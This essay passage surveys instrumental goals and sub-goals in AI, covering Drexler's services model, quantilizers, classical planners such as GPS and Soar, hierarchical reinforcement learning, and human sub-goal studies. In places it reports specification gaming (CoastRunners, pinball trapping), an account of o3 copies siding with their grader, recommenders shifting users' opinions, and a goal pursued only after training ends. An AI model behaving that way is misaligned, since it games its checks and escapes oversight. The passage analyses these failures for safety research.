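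Eric Drexler combines several of these limits in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and is much more hopeful than Soares. Drexler pictures advanced AI as a collection of *services*, each of which performs a task such as translating a book or designing a component. Developing a new service is itself a service. People could then have AI that can do almost anything without building a single agent with lasting aims of its own.

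Drexler thinks stronger optimisation can make such systems safer. Optimising a car for racing leaves it unable to carry a busload of passengers, because any feature that doesn't help it race slows it down. Drexler expects optimisation to strip away what an AI system doesn't need for its task in the same way, if the objective is limited in space, time and scope and the objective function penalises resource use and unintended effects. Planning to seize extra resources would then be wasteful, because the planning itself uses resources.

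Soares and Drexler do not contradict each other here. Maximising makes the broom stop when the penalty is 0.02 and continue when it is 0. Drexler's conclusion depends on the penalties, which somebody has to set. Drexler suggests that models trained to predict human approval could help with the unintended effects, which is plausible for a spilled bucket but harder for effects nobody has seen before.

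Drexler's book says that an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's route, because optimisation would remove the unneeded ability. That expectation has not held up, since a single language model can now do both. Drexler's argument elsewhere that broad knowledge is compatible with a narrow job has lasted better. A good translator has to know about sport, chemistry and much else, but still only turns one text into another. On this view, the limit applies to the assignment, and the system's abilities can be as broad as the job requires.

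The scale of a goal matters, as well as the resources needed to pursue it. A robot delivering one parcel has little use for a fleet of vans, but a robot delivering every parcel for the next century could use as many vans as it can get. Drexler therefore expects instrumental convergence only for goals of indefinite scope and duration.

Yet Drexler also reports a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that complicates this restriction. Playing the best possible game of chess is a narrow goal, but turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery would serve it. The game takes place on one board and ends within hours, but "best" sets no limit on how well the system should play. Similarly, the broom's trouble came from trying to raise the probability that the cauldron was full, not from the cauldron's size.

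### Choosing at random among good actions

Another proposal is to optimise less hard. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, called a system that does this a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, gives the example of a maximiser that is given the job of making money on the stock market and does so regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer needs a *base distribution* D, which gives the probability that some trusted source, such as a person, would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks at random from those in proportion to D. Suppose Mickey has records of 1,000 ways people have filled cauldrons. With q = 0.1, the broom keeps the 100 that score best and picks one at random.

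The benefit is a limit on how much more likely any action can become. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If people flood the workshop once in 1,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 floods it at most once in 100. A maximiser would flood it every time if flooding scored best.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) turns this into a guarantee about performance. Let *U* be the score the designer wrote down and *I* the part of the designer's wishes that *U* leaves out. If *I* is never positive and averages at least −*k* when people act, then the quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected *U* minus *k*/*q*. A smaller *q* gives a higher expected *U* but a weaker guarantee. At *q* = 1 the system imitates people, and as *q* approaches 0 it comes to maximise *U* over the things people do.

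The guarantee fails if the missing part can also be positive without limit. For example, people filling a cauldron may also mop the floor, which the score ignores. Ranking attempts by fullness could then discard the ones that included mopping. Carey shows that in this setting only plain imitation has any guarantee.

The method also depends on the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, and then asks where trusted distributions come from. For a job that no person has done, there may be no distribution to sample from.

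The limit weakens quickly if a system applies the rule to one step at a time. With q = 0.1, the rule can make an action 10 times more likely at each step, so over the parcel robot's 6 steps a particular route can become a million times more likely. The rule then gives no protection against a disastrous route that people take once in a million trips. Carey treats a whole policy as a single action, which avoids the compounding but requires ranking complete policies.

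Carey also tested the method in three simulated environments where the written reward was a poor guide to the real aim. In the first, a car between two hills had to reach a finishing line but got reward for being further to the right. When trained to maximise that reward, it stayed on the right-hand hill. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards but got reward for leaning forwards, and the same kind of training made it lean forwards and fall over. The third was a pinball game in which the designer wanted a high score without trapping the ball between two bumpers, but a player trained to maximise the written reward trapped the ball.

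Quantilizers, which learned from recordings of people playing, did better than the maximisers on the real aim in all three environments. Compared with a system that simply imitated the recordings, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two environments. The theory offered a guarantee only in pinball. These results support the claim that mild optimisation avoids some of the harm of maximising, but they don't show that it usually does better than no optimisation. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) also covers quantilizers in its results, so choosing at random doesn't settle whether a system will seek resources.

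### Whether trained systems maximise

In the cauldron argument, Mickey writes the broom's program, which maximises a utility function. Developers train present AI systems instead, and a trained policy may contain no search and no utility function. If so, the argument would be correct about a kind of machine that nobody has built, but it would not apply to present systems.

Two works add that exact maximising is out of reach in any case. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the classical picture's assumption of unlimited computing a serious drawback. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) holds that real agents, human or artificial, satisfice because their information, time and computing power are limited, and it treats the decision to stop as one way of allocating limited resources.

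This observation is correct, but it doesn't answer Soares, whose program was never meant to examine every action, only to find as high a score as its resources allow. If someone raises the budget, an agent that stopped because its budget ran out will carry on, but one that stopped because the cauldron was full enough will not. Simon's word applies to both agents, but only the second has a task in Yudkowsky's sense.

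Current language-model agents usually stop when the work appears to be done. The loop ends when the model returns an answer instead of requesting another tool, or when the surrounding software reaches a limit on steps or spending. This is good for users but weak evidence about what the model is doing. A satisficer would stop at that point, but so would a maximiser for which further checking wasn't worth the time or compute, or a policy that had merely learned to end a finished job with a report. An experimenter could distinguish some of these by reducing the time and compute each check needs while leaving the job unchanged. The maximiser would then check more, while a satisficer that had already passed its threshold would not.

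An AI system can fail by continuing past the point where a task should end or by stopping too early. Carey recalls a system that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and circled repeatedly to hit the same boost, because this scored more than finishing the race. Training rewarded the system for collecting points without limit, although players treated the race as a task with an end. A model that sides with its grader, as the copies of o3 often did, would probably stop once its work was good enough to satisfy the grader, even if the user's problem remained. Neither case shows how often agents overrun or fall short of ordinary assignments.

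Training may also push systems towards greater persistence. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that persistence is important for reaching hard objectives, and doubts that a mind without it could match humanity's achievements in science and engineering. *Math for AI safety* suggests that competition may over time select for agents that look like maximisers, even if nobody designed them that way.

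The argument from hard objectives is persuasive about how a system behaves before it succeeds. A mathematician who refuses to give up on a proof can still go home when it is finished, whereas the broom flooded the workshop by adding water after the cauldron was full. Training that rewards persistence leads to the broom's behaviour only if it also teaches the system to keep going when little is left to gain. That could happen if training does not penalise extra effort.

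Training can also leave the scale of a goal undetermined. If every practice run contains one parcel, then "deliver this parcel" and "deliver as many parcels as possible, for ever" lead to the same reward, much as training with red doors left it open whether the maze agent pursued doors or redness. Training does put some pressure against the larger goal, since a robot that spent a run preparing for next year's parcels would lose the reward for today's. But that pressure applies only when pursuing the larger goal reduces the robot's reward during the run, so it disappears if the robot waits until training is over to pursue it.

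### A difference of scope

In alignment research, a task is a goal with limited scope. "Fill the cauldron" can describe either a task or an open-ended goal. It describes a task if, past some point, more effort no longer counts as an improvement under the system's way of choosing.

In practice the distinction is one of degree, even though such a point either exists or doesn't. If each precaution removes 99% of the remaining risk, the broom takes no precautions when the penalty for each is 0.02, one when it is 0.001 and four when it is a billionth. As the penalty approaches zero, the task gradually becomes the open-ended goal, though what the broom is trying to bring about doesn't change. A very small penalty for effort may also fail to prevent harm, if the fourth precaution is the one that floods the workshop.

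The limits on a task do not automatically apply to its parts. Yudkowsky and Soares both warn that a system with a modest overall assignment might contain a process that reduces memory use as far as possible, with no level that counts as enough. Similarly, a robot with one parcel to deliver by noon could have the sub-goal "keep the key safe" with no limit on how safe the key must be.

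## How planners and learning systems build sub-goals

Programs have produced sub-goals since the 1950s. In the older methods, a sub-goal is an entry in the program's memory that an engineer can read. In later systems that learn, it is usually a target that one part of the system is rewarded for reaching. People always supply something beforehand, such as a list of actions or a way to divide up the environment.

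### Means-ends analysis

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built an early program of this kind, the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell and Simon (1958) described in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*. GPS starts with descriptions of the present and desired situations, a list of actions with their preconditions and effects, and a table showing which actions reduce which kinds of difference between the two situations.

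Its method, *means-ends analysis*, compares the two situations, picks a difference and looks up an action that would reduce it. If the action is possible, GPS applies it. If a precondition is missing, GPS makes that precondition a sub-goal and begins the comparison again. For the parcel robot, the process would run like this:

| Wanted | Present situation | Action that would help | Missing precondition |
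|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel at the destination | Parcel at the start | Carry it through the door | Door unlocked |
| Door unlocked | Door locked | Unlock the door | Robot has the key |
| Robot has the key | Key on its hook | Pick up the key | Robot beside the key |
| Robot beside the key | Robot 2 steps away | Walk | None |

GPS works down the table until it finds an action it can take, then works back up. Once the robot has the key, unlocking the door still has an unmet precondition because the door is 3 steps away, so GPS makes "robot beside the door" another sub-goal. The finished plan has the usual 6 steps.

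Marvin Minsky called such programs "difference-engines". In *Difference-Engines*, he writes that each needs a description of a desired situation and parts that act to reduce differences between the current situation and the desired one. He thought this was enough to give the impression of purpose and persistence.

However, a robot that only ever reduced the difference between its position and its destination would stop at the locked door and never deliver the parcel. If the key hangs in the opposite direction, every step towards it takes the robot further from the destination. The robot can move away for a while only because getting the key has become a goal in its own right.

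The method depends heavily on the table. If the table doesn't list unlocking as a way to deal with locked doors, GPS never forms the sub-goal of getting the key. If the key is inside the locked room, getting the key requires an open door and opening the door requires the key, so the program has to detect the loop. The order of sub-goals also matters. Unlocking requires the robot to be beside the door and to have the key. If the program starts with getting to the door, the robot walks there, leaves to fetch the key and has to walk back. Fetching the key first avoids this, but for some pairs of sub-goals neither order works.

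### The Sussman anomaly

Gerald Sussman found the standard example during doctoral research on HACKER, a program that improved with practice. HACKER kept a library of procedures for different types of problem and wrote a new one when none of them applied (Sussman, 1973, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*).

In the example, blocks A and B stand on a table, and block C stands on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The program can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block. It splits the goal into "A on B" and "B on C", and finishes one before starting the other.

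Suppose the planner starts with the sub-goal "A on B". It moves C to the table and puts A on B. It now needs to put B on C, but A is on B, so it takes A off again. It ends with B on C and A on the table.

If the program starts with "B on C" instead, it puts B on C in one move, while C is still on A. To free A, it then has to take B off C and C off A. It ends with A on B, but B is no longer on C.

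A program that detected the damage and repaired it would finish in 5 moves if it started with "A on B" and 7 if it started with "B on C". The shortest plan takes 3 moves: C to the table, B onto C, then A onto B. The first and third moves serve "A on B" and the second serves "B on C", as Dyer points out in *CS 540 Lecture Notes*. A planner can find this plan only by interrupting its work on one sub-goal to work on the other.

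Sacerdoti (1975), in *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, proposed that planners should not fix the order of actions too early. Sacerdoti's *procedural net* records a plan as a partial ordering, in which some actions must come before others and the order of the rest is left undecided. In the blocks example, the planner would leave the order open until it found that B must be clear to be moved onto C. It would then put "B on C" before "A on B", and clearing A before both.

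Both sub-goals were correct, since both hold in the finished tower. The program went wrong because it treated "A on B" as useful at any time, when it is useful only once B is on C.

### Sub-goals from getting stuck

Newell returned to sub-goals in the 1980s with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. Their program, Soar, creates a sub-goal whenever it can't determine how to proceed. They call this *universal subgoaling* (Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1987), because any decision can lead to a sub-goal.

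Soar's long-term knowledge consists of if-then rules. Some propose actions, and others express preferences, for example that one action is better than another or that an action is unacceptable. A fixed procedure reads the preferences and makes the choice. When it can't, Soar has reached an *impasse*, of which there are four kinds:

- In a *tie*, several options remain and no preference separates them.
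- In a *conflict*, the preferences contradict each other.
- In a *rejection*, the rules have ruled out the current choice and left no alternative.
- In a *no-change* impasse, nothing new gets selected, often because Soar has chosen an action that it doesn't know how to carry out.

Laird and colleagues illustrate this with the eight puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three board with one gap. In their example, Soar began with three possible moves. It chose the one that put a tile in its final position, because a rule favoured such moves, and did so without forming a sub-goal. It then had four possible moves. A rule marked one as worst because it would undo the previous move, but the other three tied, so Soar created the sub-goal of choosing among them. It could do this by working out where each move would lead.

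If the parcel robot's rules proposed walking towards either the key or the door, with no preference between them, Soar would form the sub-goal of choosing a direction. That sub-goal is a decision to make, whereas the sub-goals in the robot's GPS table all describe situations in the building. Soar can also form the GPS kind, by setting up a sub-goal to satisfy the preconditions of an action that isn't yet possible.

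Soar drops a sub-goal as soon as the impasse is over or a choice higher up changes. It then stores the result as a new rule, a process called *chunking*. In a similar situation later, the rule supplies the missing preference, so there is no impasse and no sub-goal. A practised Soar robot would therefore make the same movements towards the key as before, but without forming the sub-goal.

Soar also needs some general knowledge to get out of an impasse. Laird and colleagues gave it 52 rules for this purpose, and warned that without them it can fall into an endless series of impasses, each about how to resolve the one before. The 1987 version had no deliberate planning. Later versions added reinforcement learning and more kinds of memory, according to *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022).

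### Managers and workers

In *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, some parts of a system learn which sub-goals to set while others learn how to reach them. Geoffrey Hinton, who warned in 2026 about the sub-goals an AI might derive, helped design an early system of this kind in the 1990s. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, his paper with Dayan, models the system on a feudal estate.

Their agent had to find a hidden goal in a maze. They divided the maze into quarters, divided each quarter again, and so on, with a manager for each region at each level. A manager could order the level below to move north, south, east or west, or to search within the current region. Only the lowest level moved the agent.

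Two rules govern the hierarchy. Under *reward hiding*, a manager rewards the level below for carrying out an order, whether or not the order was a good one. A worker that fails to carry out its order gets no reward, even if its actions happen to achieve the manager's own goal. Under *information hiding*, each level receives only the information it needs for its own choices, so a worker has no access to the order its manager received.

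Dayan and Hinton compared the system with ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state without any hierarchy. In a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the feudal system was slower at first, because many low-level moves did not carry out the orders from above. It then learned much faster, and the pattern was similar when they moved the goal. They warn that they had done little to tune either method. Workers could become good at moving around before the system had found the goal, which helps when success is rare. The drawback is that workers have to learn to obey orders that may never be useful. The fixed division of the maze also caused some detours, such as a step north where south was better.

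For the parcel robot, a manager could set the sub-goal "go to the key" and give the worker a reward of 1 for arriving. The engineer's reward function still does not include the key, but the robot now has an internal reward for reaching it. The worker can't earn more by going back and forth as long as the manager sets the sub-goal only once. Repeating it would earn the manager nothing, because its own reward comes from deliveries.

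### Options and useful places to stop

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced a more general unit, the *option*, which a system follows for a period of time. An option has a set of states in which it can start, a policy π for choosing actions while it runs, and a function β that gives the probability of stopping in each state. A "fetch the key" option could start anywhere outside the locked room, walk towards the key, and stop when the robot has it. The robot could then treat each option as a single action, so it would choose three options (fetch the key, open the door, deliver the parcel) instead of six separate steps.

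An option doesn't need a sub-goal. "Walk for ten steps, then stop" is an option, even though where it ends may not matter. Sutton, Precup and Singh introduce sub-goals separately, as a way to improve options. A designer can give the stopping states different values and train the option's policy to finish in a high-value one.

To find states worth using as sub-goals, McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals*, had the agent look for what its successful runs had in common. The robot might take a different route through the corridors on each of fifty successful deliveries, but on every one it has the key at some point and passes through the doorway. A state that successful runs share in this way is often called a *bottleneck*. In small grid worlds, they found that sub-goals discovered this way sped up learning, and that the agent could reuse its ability to reach them on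 related tasks.

The method has trouble when there are several good routes. If the building has two doors with different keys, neither key appears in every successful run. Every successful run also includes the start and the destination, so the designer needs some way to exclude them. Some versions also use failed runs. A strict version that rejects any state found in a failed run would reject the key if the robot once picked it up and then got lost. All versions need some successful runs to compare, whereas a feudal worker can learn without any.

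A well-chosen sub-goal can still slow planning if the agent learns a poor route to it. In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) used two rooms joined by a gap. The agent started in one room and earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other, but it received a reward of −1 for each step in an area between the start and the gap. The gap is a natural sub-goal, and the shortest path to it runs through that area. An agent that had learned this path as an option was slower to plan its whole route than an agent with no options.

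The remedy is to keep the original reward inside the sub-task and add a value for stopping in the chosen state. If the option stops at step K, in state S, its score is R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹R_K + γᴷ⁻¹z(S), where z is the stopping value. With an option trained this way, the agent went around the costly area and planned much faster than with single actions. Planning eventually found the best route in every case, so the choice of sub-goal affected only the speed of planning.

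Sutton, Machado and colleagues set the stopping value to the state's estimated value in the main task plus a bonus. Without the bonus, the sub-task would more or less repeat the main task. The bonus gives the sub-goal a higher value in the sub-task than it currently has in the main task. How well the option respects the main task depends on the size of the bonus.

Suppose the 2-step route to the robot's key crosses a wet floor, with a reward of −0.2 per step, while a dry detour takes 4 steps, and γ is 0.9. The detour is better for the delivery as a whole, with a total of 0.48 against 0.21 for the wet route. If stopping at the key is worth 1, the wet route scores −0.2 − 0.18 + 0.9 = 0.52 and the detour scores 0.73, so the option takes the detour. If stopping is worth 3, the wet route scores 2.32 and the detour scores 2.19, so the option crosses the wet floor.

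### Plans written in words

A language-model agent can form a sub-goal by writing it down. If it is asked to take a parcel to room 12, it may write a list of steps that includes fetching the key. The list stays in the model's input at each later step, so "fetch the key" can influence what the model does next much as a user's instruction would. Nobody has to enter a table of differences and actions, because the model's pretraining text included many descriptions of locked doors.

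The agent can also delegate a step by writing a prompt for another run of the same model, or for a different model, and reading the reply. This resembles the feudal system, including its information hiding, because the delegate knows only what its prompt and tools provide. A delegate with the prompt "bring the key from reception" cannot tell that the key is for one door, or that a spare would also work. The agent can include the reason by writing a longer prompt.

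A language model's written plan is weaker evidence of a sub-goal than an entry in GPS's memory. GPS acts on its entries, but a language model can write down a step and then do something else, or do something it never wrote down. If an engineer deleted "robot has the key" from GPS's memory, GPS would stop looking for the key unless it derived the sub-goal again from the locked door. Deleting that line from a language model's plan may have even less effect, because the model can fetch the key without writing the step again.

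### How a sub-goal relates to its parent

Each of these methods produces a sub-goal to serve another goal, its parent. Pei Wang, who designed the reasoning program NARS, argues that this connection often does not last.

NARS is designed on the assumption that it will always have too little knowledge, time and memory. As Wang explains in *The self-organization of goals*, it derives a goal B from a goal A when it has a belief that achieving B will help to achieve A. B then receives a *desire-value*, which combines the support B gets from all the goals NARS has considered, and NARS pursues B only if that value is high enough. From then on, NARS handles B independently of A, so B can outlast A, unlike an ordinary computer subroutine, which never outlasts the program that called it.

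Wang calls the result *goal alienation*. A sub-goal can continue after its parent goal is finished or abandoned, and can even interfere with the parent goal. Wang allows this because tracking where every goal came from takes too many resources, and because a sub-goal may be useful again later. Wang suggests that activities people do for pleasure, such as listening to music and playing games, usually began as means to something else.

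A simple test is to open the door while the robot is on its way to the key, so that it no longer needs the key.

| Method | What the robot does next |
|---|---|
| GPS | Follows its finished plan, unless it compares the situations again |
| Soar | Drops the sub-goal once its rules favour another action higher up |
| Feudal learning | Follows the order until it enters a new region and the manager can choose again |
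| Options | Continues until the option's stopping condition holds, unless the designer allows interruptions |
| NARS | Continues if the key still has a high desire-value for any reason |
| Language-model delegate | Continues until it sees the open door and understands that this matters, or gets a new prompt |

Wang's description therefore fits several designs, but Wang also makes the stronger claim that goal alienation is inevitable in any truly intelligent system: "To ban it means to ban intelligence all together." Soar is evidence against this. Laird and colleagues agree that ending sub-goals promptly usually takes a lot of computation, but it takes little in Soar, because Soar creates every goal itself and records what each one depends on.

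Chunking can still lead to something similar to alienation. If a Soar robot has learned the rule "prefer walking to the key", and the rule does not check the lock, the robot will keep visiting the key after the building gets an automatic door, even though it no longer has the sub-goal that produced the rule. Laird and colleagues list recovery from such over-general rules among the abilities Soar lacked in 1987.

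John Wentworth and David Lorell are more optimistic about the connection. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, they imagine someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake, and who has run out of cocoa. This person does not mind if the oven melts after the cake is done, but if it melts while they are out buying cocoa, there will be no cake. The sub-goal of getting cocoa therefore has implicit limits that the final goal lacks, because pursuing it must not spoil anything else needed for the cake.

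Wentworth and Lorell then imagine a chef whose final goal is a restaurant's success. The chef does not know what customers will order tomorrow and works beside other chefs, so it makes sense to save ingredients, leave counters clear and put eggs where others can find them. This looks to them like *corrigibility*, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. They think such reasoning comes naturally with sub-goals and needs no "special sauce".

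The argument is right that a good plan limits how the robot pursues its sub-goals. The robot should not bend the key, block the door or use up its battery on the way. But the Sussman anomaly shows that a program can have sub-goals without such limits. The sub-goal "A on B" needed the limit "but not before B is on C", and the program had no way to represent it. Similarly, a feudal worker gets its reward for reaching the key even if it drains the battery, unless the manager's order rules that out. A system has these limits only if its designers or its training put them there.

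One reader of the essay suggested using prices to do this. Suppose the robot's battery holds 10 units of charge, the rest of the trip needs 5, and the robot can reach the key quickly for 6 units or slowly for 3. A sub-task that optimises only for speed uses 6 units and leaves only 4. If the price of each unit is high enough, it takes the slow option. Another reader replied that the mathematics linking prices to the best division of resources assumes that one party's demand for something doesn't depend on who else has it. The robot's sub-tasks arguably break this assumption, since the charge used to reach the key is wasted unless the walk to the door also gets enough.

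Even where the limits hold, they protect only what is needed for the parent goal. Wentworth and Lorell accept that their chef might willingly harm a taxi driver in another city. Similarly, a robot with good reasons to look after the key and the door may have no reason to avoid a visitor's foot.

One proposal would widen the protection by building a system whose highest goals have the same built-in limits as sub-goals. The system would try not to interfere with anything that a wide range of final goals depends on, such as money or clear counters. A critic predicted that it would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, since these are useful for almost anything. The reply was that the limits would forbid this wherever it interfered with other agents' plans, and that the system would have to leave the batteries and robots available for others to use.

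In the robot's building, that would mean keeping the corridors clear and returning the key to its hook, which would help almost everyone. But the limits come from what many goals have in common, so they would not protect something that one person values for its own sake, such as an old carpet that the robot's wheels are wearing out.

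## When optimisation produces sub-goals and when it does not

GPS and the feudal system set sub-goals because their designers gave them a way to do so. An engineer could also leave out any such mechanism, reward the parcel robot only for deliveries, and optimise its behaviour as far as possible. Whether that robot would have the sub-goal of getting the key depends on what "sub-goal" means. It can mean any of the following:

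- *A state with instrumental value.* Having the key improves the robot's prospects of delivering the parcel, whatever the robot has inside it.
- *A represented target.* Something inside the robot stands for "has the key" and directs its actions until it has the key.
- *A persisting motive.* The robot keeps seeking the key even when the key no longer helps with the delivery.

Optimisation alone does not guarantee sub-goals in any of these senses. States gain instrumental value when early actions affect how much a system can achieve later. For a system to represent such a state as a target, there usually has to be a further reason, such as limited computation. If a motive persists and reduces performance at all, the system is not behaving optimally, although training can leave such a motive behind.

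### How the key gets its value

The *Bellman equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here V(s) is the highest expected total reward the robot can get from state s onwards. For each action a, the equation adds the immediate reward r(s, a) to the discounted average value of the possible next states s′, each weighted by its probability P. V(s) is the largest of these totals.

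Nothing in the robot's building is random, so each action leads to a single next state. Suppose γ is 0.9. At the door with the key, the robot is one step from delivery. That step earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, so the state is worth 1. One step further back, the immediate reward is 0 and the next state is worth 1, so the state is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In general, a state n steps from delivery is worth 0.9ⁿ⁻¹.

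| State | Steps to delivery | Value |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, without the key | 6 | 0.590 |
| Where the key hangs, holding the key | 4 | 0.729 |
| At the door, holding the key | 1 | 1 |
| At the door, without the key | 7 | 0.531 |

A robot at the door without the key has to walk 3 steps to the key, 3 steps back and 1 step through the door. Having the key at the door is therefore worth 0.469. The robot is worse off at the door without the key than at the start, even though the door is nearer to the destination.

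An engineer can calculate these values by setting them all to 0 and repeatedly applying the equation to every state. After one round, only the state at the door with the key has a positive value. The start gets its value of 0.590 in the sixth round, and the door without the key gets its value of 0.531 in the seventh. The value of the delivery reward has then spread backwards to states that earn no reward themselves.

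Once the calculation is finished, the robot only has to compare the neighbouring states and move to the one with the highest value. It fetches the key every time, but its memory contains a list of states and numbers, with no entry for "get the key".

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, show how to look for instrumental value without calculating anything. They draw a diagram of variables, including the system's decision and its utility, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. A diagram allows an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if and only if a path runs from the decision, through that variable, to the utility. For the robot, a path runs from its choice of route through the key and the door to the delivery. The route also affects how much dust the wheels stir up, but no path leads from the dust to the delivery.

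The main example is a system that recommends posts and gets utility from clicks. The posts can change the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, so changing opinions may be useful to the system. The proposed fix is to reward the system for the clicks that a separate model of the user's original preferences would predict. This removes the path in the diagram that runs through the user's changed opinions. To draw such a diagram, the designer needs to know what affects what, and a path shows only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is.

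### Optimisation without sub-goals

Many optimisation problems have no intermediate outcome worth seeking. For example, a program can fit a straight line to measurements by using a formula to find the slope and height that minimise the squared errors. A program that uses gradient descent instead will pass through many other lines, but none of them is a sub-goal, since it could reach the same final line through different ones if it started elsewhere.

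*Linear programming* finds the best value of a weighted sum within limits, such as the cheapest mixture of animal feeds that contains enough protein. The feeds don't have to be chosen in any order. One standard method, the simplex algorithm, moves between corners of the region of permitted mixtures without setting any corner as a target. But an engineer can also write the robot's Bellman equation as a linear program, and the solution gives the same value, 0.729, for holding the key. Whether states have instrumental value therefore depends on the problem, not the method of solving it.

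A thermostat compares the temperature with a setting and switches on the boiler if the room is too cold. Running the boiler arguably has instrumental value, since it warms the room, but the thermostat does not represent any intermediate target. It has no target of 18 degrees, for example, even though the room passes through 18 on its way from 15 to 20.

A network that labels photographs produces one label for each, and that label determines its loss. Everitt and colleagues use a similar case, a model that predicts university students' grades. The prediction affects the model's accuracy directly, with nothing in between for the model to influence. But if students saw their predictions and changed how hard they worked as a result, the model could become more accurate by making its own predictions come true.

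An image classifier may detect ears as a step in calculating whether a photograph shows a cat. Detecting ears lowers the loss during training, but the trained network doesn't act to bring about any ears.

A task with many steps may also produce no sub-goals. Suppose the robot sorts a thousand parcels into bins, and its choice of bin doesn't affect which parcel comes next. The average value of the next state in the Bellman equation is then the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The robot can sort each parcel as if it were the only one. Setting γ to 0 has the same effect in any task, because later rewards no longer count. A state is worth reaching for the sake of something later only if the robot's actions change its later options and those options affect its score.

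### Searching in stages

The delivery meets these conditions, but a robot with unlimited computation wouldn't need to represent the key as a target. It could compare every possible sequence of actions and carry out the best one.

With four possible moves at each step, there are 4⁶, or 4,096, sequences of six moves. If the robot instead looks for a 2-step route to the key, then a 3-step route from the key to the door, then a 1-step route to the destination, the three searches cover 16, 64 and 4 sequences, or 84 in total. To switch from looking for the key to looking for the door, the robot needs an internal test for "has the key", and that test serves as a goal during the first search.

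The saving grows with the length of the route. If every stage takes 3 steps, searching in stages for a 12-step route covers 256 sequences instead of about 17 million. Doubling the route to 24 steps doubles the number to 512, while a search without stages would cover about 281 trillion. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* shows that, under certain assumptions, solving a problem in levels can reduce the search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution.

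Those assumptions can fail when finishing one stage undoes another, because the robot then can't plan the stages separately. Korf (1985) gives the example of a Rubik's Cube with two squares along each edge, where all the methods known at the time had to undo sub-goals they had already achieved. Sussman's blocks caused the same problem on a smaller scale.

The figure of 84 also leaves out the work of discovering that the key matters, such as the effort a robot would waste if it searched for a crowbar first. And 4,096 is a high figure to compare it with, because many of those sequences visit the same places. If the building has 50 squares, there are only 100 possible states, because the robot can be in each square with or without the key. A search that remembers which states it has already examined would examine no more than 100.

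Sub-goals can also reduce how much information a system needs while it acts. *A space of goals* (2022) mentions "aiming off", a technique that mountaineers use in poor visibility. A walker looking for a bridge deliberately heads for a point to one side of it. On reaching the river, the walker knows which way to turn. The route is longer, but the walker doesn't have to navigate precisely.

### Planning costs and human sub-goals

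People may choose sub-goals for a similar reason. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, model a traveller who wants a short route but also wants to spend little time planning it. Going from state s to sub-goal z has the score

R(s, z) = −(number of steps) − (planning time),

averaged over the routes and planning times that a given search method might produce. The traveller then chooses the sequence of sub-goals with the best total:

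V(s) = max_z [ R(s, z) + V(z) ]

This has the same form as the Bellman equation, but the choices are sub-goals instead of single moves. The final goal is always one of the choices, so if planning took no time, an intermediate stop could never improve the score. No route through it would be shorter than the shortest direct route. In this model, the only reason to have a sub-goal is that it reduces planning time.

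Whether a sub-goal reduces the computation needed depends on the search method. In a small example, Correa and colleagues found that a sub-goal halfway along the route reduced the computation needed by two systematic search methods. It increased the computation needed by a random walk, which could otherwise have reached the goal without passing through the halfway point. For the parcel robot, making the key a sub-goal would make no difference to a random walk, since the robot can't complete a delivery without getting the key anyway.

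They compared the model with other accounts on all 11,117 possible networks of eight connected locations, and then tested people on 30 of these networks. Each participant made 30 trips, seeing only the connections from their current location during a trip and periodically seeing the full map between trips. They then asked participants which locations they would visit on the way from one place to another, or would use as a sub-goal, and analysed answers from 806 people.

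Of the accounts that derive sub-goals from a measure of efficiency, the planning-cost model predicted the answers best when combined with a search method that looks a little further ahead on each attempt. A simpler rule based on *betweenness centrality*, which measures how often a location lies on the shortest routes between other locations, predicted them even better. The rule and the planning-cost model mostly rank the same locations highly, so people may be using something like the rule as a shortcut.

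This is good evidence about which sub-goals people name, but weaker evidence that they use them to plan. Participants were told in the instructions that setting sub-goals might help. Those who named sub-goals more often did take somewhat shorter routes. But when several routes were equally short, the route a participant took agreed with the sub-goal they later named in 75.4% of cases, compared with 70.5% for a random choice among those routes.

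In *Learning to Decompose*, Li and McClelland (2025) show that a similar preference can arise without any explicit choice of sub-goals. They trained small neural networks to predict shortest routes through the 30 networks of locations from the human experiment and through 50 larger ones. When several routes were equally short, the trained networks favoured those through locations with high betweenness centrality, even though all the shortest routes had appeared equally often in training. The effect was small but consistent. It did not appear in networks trained on random walks, so familiarity with the map was not enough to produce it.

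Li and McClelland also looked inside the networks that predicted routes one step at a time, and found that they kept track of the final goal but contained little information about the next few locations. A second type of network could fill in a route in any order. If we treat the location it filled in first as its sub-goal, its sub-goals did not match people's.

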